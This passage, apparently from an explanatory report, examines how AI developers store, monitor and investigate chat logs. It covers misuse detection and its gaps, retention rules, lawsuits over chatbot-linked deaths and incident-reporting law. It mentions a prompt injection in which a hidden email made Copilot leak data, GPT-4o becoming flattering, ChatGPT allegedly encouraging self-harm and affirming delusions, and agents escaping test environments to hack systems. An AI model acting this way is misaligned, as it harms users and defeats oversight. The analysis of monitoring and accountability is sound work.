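| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Serious misuse (100 chats) | 90 | 10 |
| Everything else (9,999,900 chats) | About 10,000 | About 9,989,900 |

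The detector flags about 10,090 chats, of which 90, or about one in 112, are real misuse. The developer could truthfully say that its detector leaves 99.9% of innocent chats alone, even though about 99% of its flags are wrong.

If the developer automatically closed every flagged account, thousands of people who had done nothing wrong would lose their accounts. Sending every flag to the police would waste most of the officers' time. A human reviewer can prevent both mistakes, but would have to read about 10,000 innocent chats. These would probably be more sensitive than average, since the detector flags talk of violence, drugs and crime. At five minutes each, the reviews would take one full-time employee about 21 weeks.

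A second automated check could reduce the number of chats that reviewers read. If it dismissed 95% of the false alarms but also mistakenly dismissed a tenth of the real cases, reviewers would get about 580 chats, 81 of them real cases of misuse. Most of the people whose chats they read would still be innocent, and the developer would miss 19 cases of serious misuse instead of ten.

Who reviews the logs matters a great deal. Having a conversation read by a stranger at the developer may embarrass the user, but it rarely affects their life. A reviewer at the user's own company may know them and have a say in their promotion, but is also more likely to know if their job is security testing, which could explain requests that look like misuse.

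### When developers tell the police

American law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so OpenAI keeps suspected images for human review even when a customer has zero data retention. In November 2026, OpenAI began offering other organisations a free classifier that finds previously unknown abuse images. To use the classifier, organisations must be able to review what it flags and alert the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST, a nonprofit that OpenAI helped to found, makes free software for both tasks.

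Developers largely set their own thresholds for acting on threats of violence. OpenAI said in August 2025 that a small team reviews chats in which someone seems to be planning to harm others and can ban the account. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company may tell the police. OpenAI said at the time that it wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. If a teenager shows signs of serious self-harm, however, it may alert their parents or emergency responders. It says it shares only what they need to protect the teenager.

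OpenAI loosened its threshold for referring users to the police in February 2026, after news broke that it had banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account months before the attack without telling them. Under the revised policy, it can refer a user even if they haven't discussed a target, a method and a time.

A looser threshold for reporting users to the police should catch more attackers, but it will also send officers to more people who were venting or writing fiction. Missing an attacker can lead to many deaths, which is a strong argument for reporting doubtful cases. But a visit from armed police can end badly for someone in a mental health crisis, and people who fear such a visit may stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, even though it might have persuaded them to get help. Regular figures on how many users a developer reports, and how many of those reports the police consider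 justified, would make it easier to choose a threshold.

### The 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring organisations that use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 to let it keep their prompts and replies for at least 30 days. The two share an underlying model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards, particularly in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos 5 is available only to approved partners. The rule affected organisations that had zero data retention, including those using Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. It didn't affect people with consumer accounts, because Anthropic already kept their chats.

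Anthropic's *Covered Models* now lists six models under the rule, most recently Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic automatically deletes the text after the retention period, unless it is investigating a safety problem or the law requires it to keep the text. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, reviewers approved by Anthropic can read flagged content through a process that logs their access. Customers of Amazon's cloud service, AWS, at first had to agree to let it share their prompts and the model's replies with Anthropic, but AWS now stores and reviews them itself.

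In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule. It also acknowledged a real risk to its business, especially if competitors didn't do the same.

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on reasoning puzzles, chose not to run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions. Regulated companies had more complicated objections. A bank that lets another company store its data may have to notify its clients and change its contracts with them. Some organisations must also follow strict rules about who may see information such as drug-safety reports or privileged legal material. A law firm would have a further reason to worry after *Heppner*, in which a judge counted Anthropic's right to disclose conversations against a claim of privilege.

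The basic security argument for the rule is sound, since nobody can compare conversations they have deleted. But as Help Net Security notes, Anthropic argued only that it needed to store data "for a meaningful period of time", and didn't show why that period should be 30 days. The need to store conversations also doesn't mean that the developer has to be the one storing them.

### Searching logs that the customer keeps

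OpenAI announced an alternative, Private Safety Processing, on August 19. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's summary of OpenAI's guide for customers, explains how it works:

1. A safety classifier refers an exchange for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and reply and writes them to the customer's own storage on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud.
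3. The record stays there for 30 days, and the customer must not set it to delete any earlier. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to where the record is, but no copy.
4. Automated systems look for patterns across related records.
5. If they find one, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the alert. The customer gets the full alert.

The customer can then investigate in its own systems. If it wants to appeal a restriction, it can choose to show OpenAI the relevant text.

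OpenAI still calls this zero data retention, which is accurate for its own servers. But the customer now holds up to 30 days of encrypted conversations that it might not otherwise have kept. Convective warns that most compliance teams imagine something different when they read the phrase.

OpenAI also has a version, called Private Retention, that stores the encrypted text on its own servers. OpenAI can require particular customers to accept this version for certain models after notifying them in writing. Private Retention excludes the text from human review unless the law requires that review.

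News of Anthropic's alternative leaked the day after OpenAI's announcement, and Anthropic confirmed it on September 1, calling it Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes the change to pushback from businesses. Anthropic says it designed the system with more than 100 customers, including some of the largest American banks.

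Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of a customer's traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or requests made with stolen login details. When it finds a pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team can retrieve and feed into the tools it uses for other alerts. According to Pogorelec, a Safety Case contains no prompts or replies, so the team has to look those up in its own storage.

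Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage. "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection," said Munish Kumar Sharma, Wells Fargo's chief information security officer. The bank has kept the power to store and read the logs and given Anthropic only the power to monitor them.

Both systems had reached some business customers by December 2026. OpenAI started rolling out Private Safety Processing in phases on September 22. It had also promised a technical white paper that month. The paper has since appeared, and OpenAI refers customers to the paper's appendix for more about Private Retention.

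Anthropic took longer to let business customers keep prompts and replies on their own servers. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported the change on November 23, and Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, confirmed the next day that the system is in public beta. Eligible customers can use it on Anthropic's own platform and through Amazon and Google, with Microsoft to follow. In some cloud deployments, Amazon or Google runs the monitoring, and the data never leaves that company's systems. In the meantime, Anthropic lets some customers use the Fable models with ordinary zero data retention for their own internal applications, but it can withdraw this exception.

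| | 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Anthropic or the cloud platform | The customer, or OpenAI under Private Retention | The customer, if it chooses to |
| Who holds the keys | Normally whoever stores the text | The customer, if it turns on its own keys | The customer, if it chooses to |
| What software reads | Each exchange, then the stored text | Each exchange, then flagged and sampled ones together | Each exchange, then a rolling window of traffic |
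| Who reviews flags | Anthropic or the cloud platform | The customer | The customer, if it opts for fully automated monitoring |
| What the developer learns | The text of flagged chats, if it stores them | The alert's category and severity | No text; Anthropic's announcement mentions alerts going only to the customer |
| What exceptions remain | Longer storage for investigations and legal duties | Suspected child abuse images, and human review for some customers after notice | Anthropic's general zero-retention terms allow storage to obey the law or combat misuse |

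Gogia thinks the companies agree that developers should monitor for misuse but disagree about how much of the original text a developer needs in addition to the alerts. When he compared them in August, Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI was content to leave the case with the customer. Anthropic has since moved most of the way towards OpenAI's position.

### If the customer is the abuser

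Both systems work best when the customer wants to catch the misuse. A bank would want to know that someone has stolen its access key, or that one of its AI agents has broken into a database. But if a company's owners are using the model to commit fraud, the alert goes to the people committing it.

OpenAI says it also receives a signal that gives a category and a severity. The signal doesn't prove much, but it is enough for OpenAI to ask questions or suspend the account. OpenAI can also use a power called Safety Retention, which lets its staff read chats that classifiers have flagged, when this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It has to tell the customer in writing first, which reassures honest customers but also warns any who are misusing the service.

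Anthropic chooses which organisations are eligible. It says that under the temporary exception for the Fable models, its usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic. Those classifiers could stop an obviously harmful request from a dishonest customer. But they check exchanges one at a time, which Anthropic says isn't sufficient against the most sophisticated misuse. If only the customer receives the Safety Case, the extra monitoring does little to stop a customer who is involved in the misuse. Anthropic could largely solve this by receiving the category and severity of each alert, as OpenAI does, and honest customers would lose little privacy.

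Help Net Security points out that the customer becomes responsible for the queue of alerts, but even an honest customer may lack the staff to deal with them. Wells Fargo has a large security team, while a housing charity may have nobody who can tell whether an alert was caused by a stolen key or a volunteer working late.

Suppose the 10 million chats in the invented example came equally from 1,000 organisations. Each would get about ten flags. The 90 real cases could involve at most 90 organisations, so at least 910 would see only false alarms. After a year of these, a busy employee could easily dismiss the first real alert. The developer could more easily notice that the same attack had hit several customers, but only if it learned enough about their alerts to connect them.

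Moving the review to the customer also affects reports to the police. A developer that knows only that an alert is severe and concerns violence can't tell whether a threat is imminent or part of a novel. It would have to ask the customer for the text or let the customer decide whether to make a report.

### Improving a detector without seeing its mistakes

A classifier improves when its developers learn which flags were wrong. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards makes this harder because, as Pogorelec reports, Anthropic's staff can't read the conversations and the company doesn't use them to train models or classifiers. OpenAI sees only the text that customers choose to share.

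OpenAI suggests that customers might share text to appeal, to explain legitimate work or to support an investigation into confirmed abuse. Appeals will mostly reveal false alarms, because customers have reason to complain when OpenAI wrongly restricts their accounts. Attacks that the software misses don't lead to appeals, so OpenAI may learn about them only after they have caused harm.

Developers can also test their classifiers on invented chats and pay experts to attack their models. They can learn from consumer chats too, including flagged ones that they may use for training. But businesses use AI differently from consumers, so a classifier trained mainly on consumer chats may misclassify a bank's security tests or a hospital's questions about poisons.

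Customers could help without sharing any text by telling the developer whether each alert was real, false or uncertain. In the invented example, the developer would learn that about 10,000 of its 10,090 flags were wrong, but not why. To find out why, it could ask customers to write imaginary chats that would trigger the same mistake. This would be extra work for customers, so the developer might need to offer a discount or include the work in the contract.

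### Whether software counts as a reader

OpenAI promises that its personnel can't see the text. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* argues that this promise doesn't cover OpenAI's systems. Software has to decrypt encrypted text before it can search it for a pattern, wherever the text is stored. Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, described the company's monitoring as "done via automated systems we provide to you", which confirms that the developer's software reads the text.

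The companies reply that the software reports very little and that nobody at the developer can see the data it processes. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, describes techniques that could make it possible to check such a claim. One is confidential computing, in which a chip protects data even while a program is using it, so that whoever runs the machine can't read it. Another is remote attestation, in which the chip signs a statement identifying the program it is running. A customer could check that statement against a version of the program that independent experts had examined, and release its key only if the two matched.

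Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the problems these techniques leave unsolved. An update could change a program that reports only a category into one that reports whole sentences. Experts would therefore have to examine every new version, but the developer would want to update its detector quickly when a new kind of attack appeared.

Gogia thinks the general approach is entirely feasible because security teams have used similar signals for decades, but he thinks customers will find it hard to verify. When *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* appeared, neither company had published an independent audit of its design or its criteria for identifying a cyberattack. OpenAI's white paper has since given customers more to examine, but it is the company's own description of its system rather than an independent audit.

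Scanning logs with software should count as access, because someone can lose an account over what the program flags, and the program's owner can change what it looks for. But it intrudes much less than human review, since no employee learns about, or can gossip about, a client's divorce or a planned merger. Nissenbaum's theory judges a flow of information partly by who receives it and on what conditions. Under that theory, sending a developer a one-word label for a chat is very different from sending the chat.

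Courts may disagree with the companies about what counts as access. Neither company has said whether someone suing it could obtain logs stored on a customer's servers. American discovery rules cover documents a party controls as well as those it holds, so the answer may depend on whether the developer could make its software retrieve and decrypt the logs.

### What consumers get instead

Neither system is for consumers. According to Axios, OpenAI designed Private Safety Processing for eligible business and API customers, and its zero data retention controls don't apply to the Free, Go, Plus or Pro versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI's reviewers can open flagged chats from any of these accounts. A person who asks ChatGPT about a medical problem therefore has less protection from those reviewers than a bank that uses OpenAI's model to format a spreadsheet.

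The difference has practical reasons. Alerts have to go to someone other than the suspect, and a person with their own account has no security department to receive them. Developers can also vet a bank before giving it special terms, while almost anyone can open a consumer account.

Consumers get more direct help, such as pointers to crisis services and alerts to parents. By default, parents don't see their teenager's conversations.

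Developers could still offer consumers some of what they have built for businesses. They could encrypt stored chats, let reviewers open only those that software has flagged, and tell users afterwards if a reviewer read a chat and found nothing wrong. At present, those users may never find out. If developers worry that these notices would help abusers learn what triggers a flag, they could delay the notices or leave out the reason.

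### Studying chats in bulk

Developers also monitor logs to find out how people use their models overall and which kinds of misuse are spreading. In December 2024 Anthropic published a paper on Clio, a system that answers such questions without anyone reading individual chats. A model first summarises each chat, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and the model describes each group. Clio then discards groups that contain too few people and checks the rest for private details. An analyst might learn, without seeing any tenant's question, that many users ask about eviction deadlines.

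The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they already knew. It reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. On real chats, it revealed a network of accounts using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. The coordinated activity broke Anthropic's rules, although no single conversation did. Clio also helped find false alarms, such as questions about combat in the game Dungeons & Dragons that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged as real violence.

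Clio is much less useful for rare misuse. If the 100 serious cases in the invented example concerned different crimes, they probably wouldn't form a group large enough for Clio to report. The accuracy figure measures how well Clio identifies topics, not how well it protects people. Users' privacy depends on a model following instructions to leave out private details, and on another automated check catching any that the model misses. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, authorised staff can trace a group back to the accounts in it, so users then depend on the company's rules about access. Anthropic said it didn't punish users automatically based on Clio's results.

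Later systems have tried to improve both privacy and detection. In 2025 researchers at Google proposed Urania, which groups and describes chats much as Clio does but adds random noise. The noise puts a mathematical limit on how much any one chat can affect the results, which is a stronger privacy guarantee than Clio's. It also makes the results less detailed, especially about unusual topics. In OpenAI's large study of ChatGPT use, published the same year, classifiers labeled the messages so that the researchers didn't have to read them.

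In February 2025, Anthropic described a method called hierarchical summarisation, which it used to monitor Claude's use of computers. A model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, so that a reviewer can notice a scheme such as a click farm, which generates fake visits to websites. Unlike Clio, this method can flag a single suspicious account for a reviewer. The reviewer reads less of an innocent person's conversation this way, but someone still has to open the log to find out whether a summary is wrong.

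## How incidents are investigated from logs

When monitoring fails and harm or a near miss follows, investigators use the same logs to reconstruct what the AI system did and why. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), collecting incident reports doesn't reduce risk unless someone works out the causes, and this analysis is still at an early stage.

Outsiders usually lack the evidence to investigate an AI incident. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public databases of AI incidents rely on news stories and voluntary submissions, which rarely include the system's inputs and reasoning. A database could therefore file two crashes by the same self-driving car under one heading, even if the car braked unexpectedly in one and misread a stop sign in the other.

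### What an investigator needs

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents into three groups, and one incident can involve all three. System factors come from how a company built or configured the AI, including its training data and hidden instructions. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an unclear request, a broken tool or a web page containing malicious commands. Cognitive errors are failures in handling the task, such as overlooking or misunderstanding a document. The researchers use "cognitive" to describe visible behaviour and don't assume that an AI thinks like a person.

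Take the tenant whose housing charity's chatbot gave her the wrong deadline for challenging an eviction. The charity's hidden instructions may have contained an old deadline. She may not have mentioned what kind of tenancy she had. A search tool may have returned a page about another country's law, or the model may have had all the right information and still got the answer wrong. Her copy of the chat could look the same in every case, so an investigator would need evidence from several places:

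| Evidence | What it could show | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, replies and files | What she asked and what the chatbot told her | The tenant, the charity and the developer |
| Hidden instructions | Whether the charity supplied an old deadline | The charity, and the developer if it keeps requests |
| Tool actions and results | Whether a search returned the wrong law | The charity and whoever runs the tool |
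| Model version and settings | Whether a recent update changed the answer | The developer; the charity may know which model it requested |
| The model's full reasoning | Whether the right deadline came up before the reply | The developer |
| Safety flags | Whether software noticed a problem | The developer, or the charity if alerts go there |
| Staff decisions | Who saw a flag or complaint, and what they did | The organisation whose staff made them |

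In 2025 security researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public notices didn't explain why Copilot followed the instructions. Ezell and colleagues argue that investigators would need the email, the prompts, the model's reasoning and a record of changes to Copilot's defences to find the cause and check the fix.

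Some causes of incidents don't appear in any single conversation. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, excessively flattering. OpenAI thought the cause might be a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial. To find such a cause, an investigator would need a record of those changes. A model's reasoning is often useful too, but it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

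An investigator can test a suspected cause by running the conversation again. A model's output is partly random, so one rerun proves little. Suppose a charity's chatbot gives the wrong deadline in 300 of 1,000 reruns, but in only four of 1,000 after the investigator removes an outdated line from the chatbot's instructions. That line is very likely the main cause. The test requires the same model version, the original settings and the complete input, so it works only if the developer has kept a working copy of the model, which it may no longer offer.

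Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to store complete logs for a set period by default, and to keep them longer if an investigation begins or if the AI does risky work, such as making purchases. Logs would be redacted in published incident reports. With zero data retention, the developer may have nothing to examine. The researchers suggest that strict rules about who gets zero retention could make misuse rarer, but accidents can still happen at a carefully vetted customer, such as a hospital.

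It isn't settled who along the chain should provide the evidence. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists this as an open research question, along with whether organisations could analyse logs jointly through secure multi-party computation, which calculates a shared result without revealing each side's data. The charity and the developer might use it to count the tenants who received the wrong deadline, but somebody would still have to read a tenant's chat to find out why she received it.

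### The Raine family's copy

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents found the chats when they searched his devices, and they sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that without this search, OpenAI's role "would have remained hidden forever".

The parents allege that ChatGPT drew their son away from his family and encouraged his plans. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but never stopped a conversation. By their account, the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The systems scored the last photograph he uploaded at 0% for self-harm, they say.

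The complaint doesn't make clear whether these scores came from OpenAI's records or from running the chats through its moderation tool afterwards. If they were calculated afterwards, they would show only that OpenAI's software could produce a warning, not that it had produced one at the time.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused a teenager's death by suicide. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company told the court the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts from years before he used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the parents quoted "selective portions" of the chats. The company filed the transcripts under seal, but the family later chose to keep only part of them secret.

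Both sides have read the conversations and still disagree about why the user died. The same log can contain a hundred suggestions to seek help and replies that made things worse. It can show what ChatGPT wrote, but a court also needs evidence about the rest of his life to decide whether those replies caused his death.

### The chats Suzanne Adams's estate couldn't get

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. He had posted several hours of YouTube videos showing him scrolling through his ChatGPT conversations. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that the chatbot told him he wasn't mentally ill and affirmed his belief that his mother was watching him.

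The public chats include no specific conversation about him killing Adams or himself. Her estate, which is suing OpenAI and Microsoft, says OpenAI declined to provide the full chat history. The missing chats could show that ChatGPT encouraged him, that it urged him to get help, or that he never mentioned his plans. OpenAI called the deaths "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it would review the court filings, but its statement didn't address the allegations or explain why it had withheld the chats.

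Adams had never used ChatGPT, so she had no copy of her son's conversations with it and no way of knowing what it was telling him about her. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* gives cases like hers, in which a user harms someone else after talking to an AI, as one reason courts may need users' logs.

Soelberg's estate has filed a separate federal lawsuit. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause it because of the Adams case, but in April 2026 the judge let both cases continue, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged violence against others is a different question from whether it encouraged self-harm. Both estates need the same log to answer these questions.

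Lawyers can demand the missing chats through discovery, but this takes time. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 cases, including those over Raine's and Adams's deaths, partly to handle shared discovery. A year after Adams died, the court was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

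### The account OpenAI had already banned

OpenAI banned a teenager's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police, and she opened another. In February 2026, aged 18, she killed eight people, six of them children, in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge before killing herself. OpenAI has acknowledged the ban and the second account, and Sam Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company hadn't alerted the police. Survivors, families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI for negligence, and the court has not yet ruled.

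On December 3, 2026, OpenAI lost its bid to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations sealed. According to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that the company hadn't shown compelling reasons for secrecy. Many of the conversations had already appeared in the press. OpenAI cited the police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but the police hadn't asked for sealing and the province opposed it. The company also failed to show that the Stored Communications Act applied to ChatGPT.

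Corley ordered the release of the chats on December 8, except those about weapons and explosives, with some narrow redactions. She refused to remove possible sexual content, because the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT responded to violent sexual prompts from someone who had identified herself as a minor, and the chatbot's responses are a central issue in the lawsuits.

Investigators need OpenAI's internal messages and case notes to learn what its staff read before the ban and why they didn't call the police, because the chats only show what the shooter wrote. Another lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's software deactivated a man's account in August 2025 for activity related to mass-casualty weapons, and that a member of its safety team reviewed the account the next day. Without a record of that review, investigators can't tell whether the employee misread the evidence or followed a bad rule.

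### What happens to chats after death

A developer doesn't automatically learn that a user has died, so the chats normally stay in the account. If the user deleted them shortly before death, OpenAI's 30-day limit for erasing deleted chats may pass before the family thinks to ask for them.

The GDPR doesn't cover dead people's data and leaves each country to make its own rules. In 2018 Germany's highest civil court gave the parents of a 15-year-old girl access to her Facebook account after she was killed by an underground train in Berlin. They hoped to learn whether her death was suicide. The court held that heirs inherit the contract for an account, and compared the account's contents to letters and diaries, which heirs also inherit. Facebook had argued that access would violate the privacy of people who had written to her. A chatbot developer would find that argument harder to make because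 no other person wrote the replies, though the user may have shared other people's secrets.

Most American states have adopted a version of a model law on dead people's online accounts. Under it, an executor can generally get the contents of someone's electronic communications only if the person consented, perhaps in a will or through an account setting. Other digital files are easier to get. If courts decide that chats with an AI aren't electronic communications, users will have less protection from subpoenas while they are alive, but their families may find it easier to read the chats after they die.

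These rules help the account holder's heirs. Adams's executor can't rely on them directly because the account belonged to her son. The rules can also expose things the user wanted to hide from those heirs. Developers could let users decide in advance whether their chats will be deleted when they die, left to a named person, or released only to an official investigator.

### Duties to keep logs and report incidents

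The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed duties to keep logs, but they cover only systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the requirements for these systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73, on reporting, also applies to high-risk systems, so it will have little practical effect before those dates.

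| Law | Main duty | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically | Throughout the system's life |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control | At least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities | Within 15 days; 10 for a death; two for widespread violations or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
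| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models must report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Developers of the most powerful models must report safety incidents | Within 72 hours |

A provider is roughly the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. A homework tutor that assesses what pupils have learned may count as high-risk, while a charity's housing chatbot or a general chatbot used at home normally wouldn't. Article 12 also doesn't expressly require the full text of conversations, so an investigator could have a record of when a system ran and what errors occurred, but not the words that caused the harm.

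Article 73 protects some evidence. A provider must investigate a serious incident, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. However, the reporting deadlines start when the provider becomes aware of the incident, and a company may never learn that a user has died.

A separate part of the AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. This duty applies to a company like OpenAI whether or not a particular use of its chatbot is high-risk. Under the voluntary code that accompanies this part of the Act, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, a developer should report the chain of events and the root cause, and keep its records of an incident for at least five years.

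The American laws concern much larger disasters. California's covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", generally a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage through, for example, AI-assisted biological weapons. It also covers deaths or injuries from stolen models or from losing control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Raine's death wouldn't fit any of these categories, and the shooting in Tumbler Ridge probably wouldn't either. New York's definitions are similar.

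None of these laws entitles a victim or a bereaved family to be told about an incident, to read the report or to get the log. California exempts incident reports from public records requests and leaves enforcement of the reporting duty to its attorney general. In Europe, anyone can complain to an authority about a breach of the AI Act, but complaining doesn't entitle them to the evidence.

Another European law, the revised Product Liability Directive, will help some victims more. It covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Someone with a plausible claim for compensation can ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. A family would still have to suspect that a chatbot played a part before making a claim.

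### When the company under investigation holds the evidence

OpenAI is the defendant in all these lawsuits and controls most of the evidence. Before answering a complaint, it can search a user's whole history, along with its own scores and staff notes. Adams's estate had to prepare its complaint from YouTube videos. Ezell and colleagues note that developers have little incentive to share some of their findings, and may not use the best methods even when they investigate.

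The conflict begins before any lawsuit, when a company decides what to record and how soon to delete it. Later, the company may also decide which records are relevant and which passages to redact. If nobody else has a record of what the company once held, even an honest company would find it hard to disprove an accusation that it deleted logs. Law360 reported that newspapers have made such an accusation against OpenAI, which rejects it.

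Privacy complicates the problem because a company may ask for the same redactions to protect a user's secrets or to protect itself. Corley's approach of checking whether the people supposedly at risk had asked for secrecy is sensible, but it works less well for people who don't know that a stranger's chat mentions them.

Developers could make their logs easier to trust by depositing a hash of each one with an independent body. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from the log, and altering even one word of the log would produce a different hash. The independent body would never see the text. An investigator who later obtained the log could calculate the hash again and compare the two. A mismatch would show that the log had been edited, and a hash without a log would show that the log had been deleted, possibly at the user's request. The method couldn't reveal anything the developer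 had failed to record.

### What outside evaluators can see

Developers have started to let some outsiders examine their work. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own staff's. It compared them to examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. The following month, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other evaluators: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays to publication.

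These evaluators are best placed to study incidents inside the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. In such cases the developer should have records of the agent's instructions, reasoning and tool actions, and it can show them to an evaluator without exposing a customer's private information. An investigator would need both these records and the hacked organisation's server records to work out what the agent did and whether it caused damage.

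Giving evaluators the same access as employees wouldn't necessarily let them read users' conversations, because Anthropic restricts which of its own staff can read them. Without the chats, an evaluator could test how often a classifier misses signs that a user is suicidal, but couldn't find out why it missed those signs in a particular teenager's case. If evaluators could read any chat, another group of strangers would have access to people's secrets. A narrower rule could let them open a specific log after a death, with permission from the family or a court.

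The evaluators also depend on the companies, which choose them and agree with them on what they may examine. Neither Adams's estate nor the families in Tumbler Ridge can order the evaluators to investigate.

### Flight recorders

In aviation, the company under investigation doesn't keep control of the main evidence. American rules require airliners to carry one recorder for flight data and another for cockpit sound. After a crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, takes the recorders and analyses them in its own laboratory. The airline and the manufacturer usually contribute technical experts, but their lawyers can't take part.

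Congress restricted the use of cockpit recordings to protect pilots' privacy. The NTSB can't release the audio to the public, and it publishes only the relevant parts of a transcript. In a lawsuit, a judge may give one side more of the material if that side needs it for a fair trial. Neither side can use the board's conclusions about the cause as evidence, because the board investigates to prevent future accidents rather than to assign blame.

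A law for AI could borrow several of these rules. It could specify what a log must contain, and require the developer to preserve the log as soon as someone reports a death and to send a copy to an independent investigator. The investigator could publish the few exchanges that explain what happened and keep the rest private.

Short retention has also destroyed evidence in aviation. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines plane in flight. The crew landed safely, but the cockpit recorder kept only the latest two hours of sound, and it recorded over the crucial part before anyone switched it off. Congress passed a law that year requiring 25-hour recorders. Similarly, if a developer erases conversation logs after 30 days, a family that begins asking questions two months after a death will have no log to examine.

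Chats are much more private than cockpit recordings. Pilots know that the recorder is on, and it captures them only at work, while a chat log may cover years of someone's illnesses, relationships and fears. Harm involving a chatbot is also harder to notice than a plane crash. Raine's parents learned about ChatGPT's part in their son's life only because they searched his devices, so an AI investigator would need families, doctors and coroners to refer cases.

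There could be far too many cases for the NTSB's approach. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. An agency couldn't investigate them all, and most of those people wouldn't want it to read their chats. It would have to focus on deaths and serious injuries, and use statistics to look for wider patterns.

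Copying the restrictions on using recordings in court would be especially risky. Families of crash victims give up some access to the evidence, but they get a public investigation by an independent agency, which also briefs them on its progress. People harmed after conversations with AI have no such agency. If legislators adopted the restrictions without creating one, Adams's estate could lose its best chance of reading the missing chats, and nobody independent would read them on its behalf.

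## How logs are used to train later models

A log that shows why a chatbot failed can also help its developer train a better one. Developers use logs to teach models what people ask for and which replies they like, and to train safety classifiers to recognize misuse or distress. Training a model on the replies people like can also teach it to flatter them. Once a model is trained, its developer can't easily remove the influence of one person's chat.

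### From a stored chat to a training example

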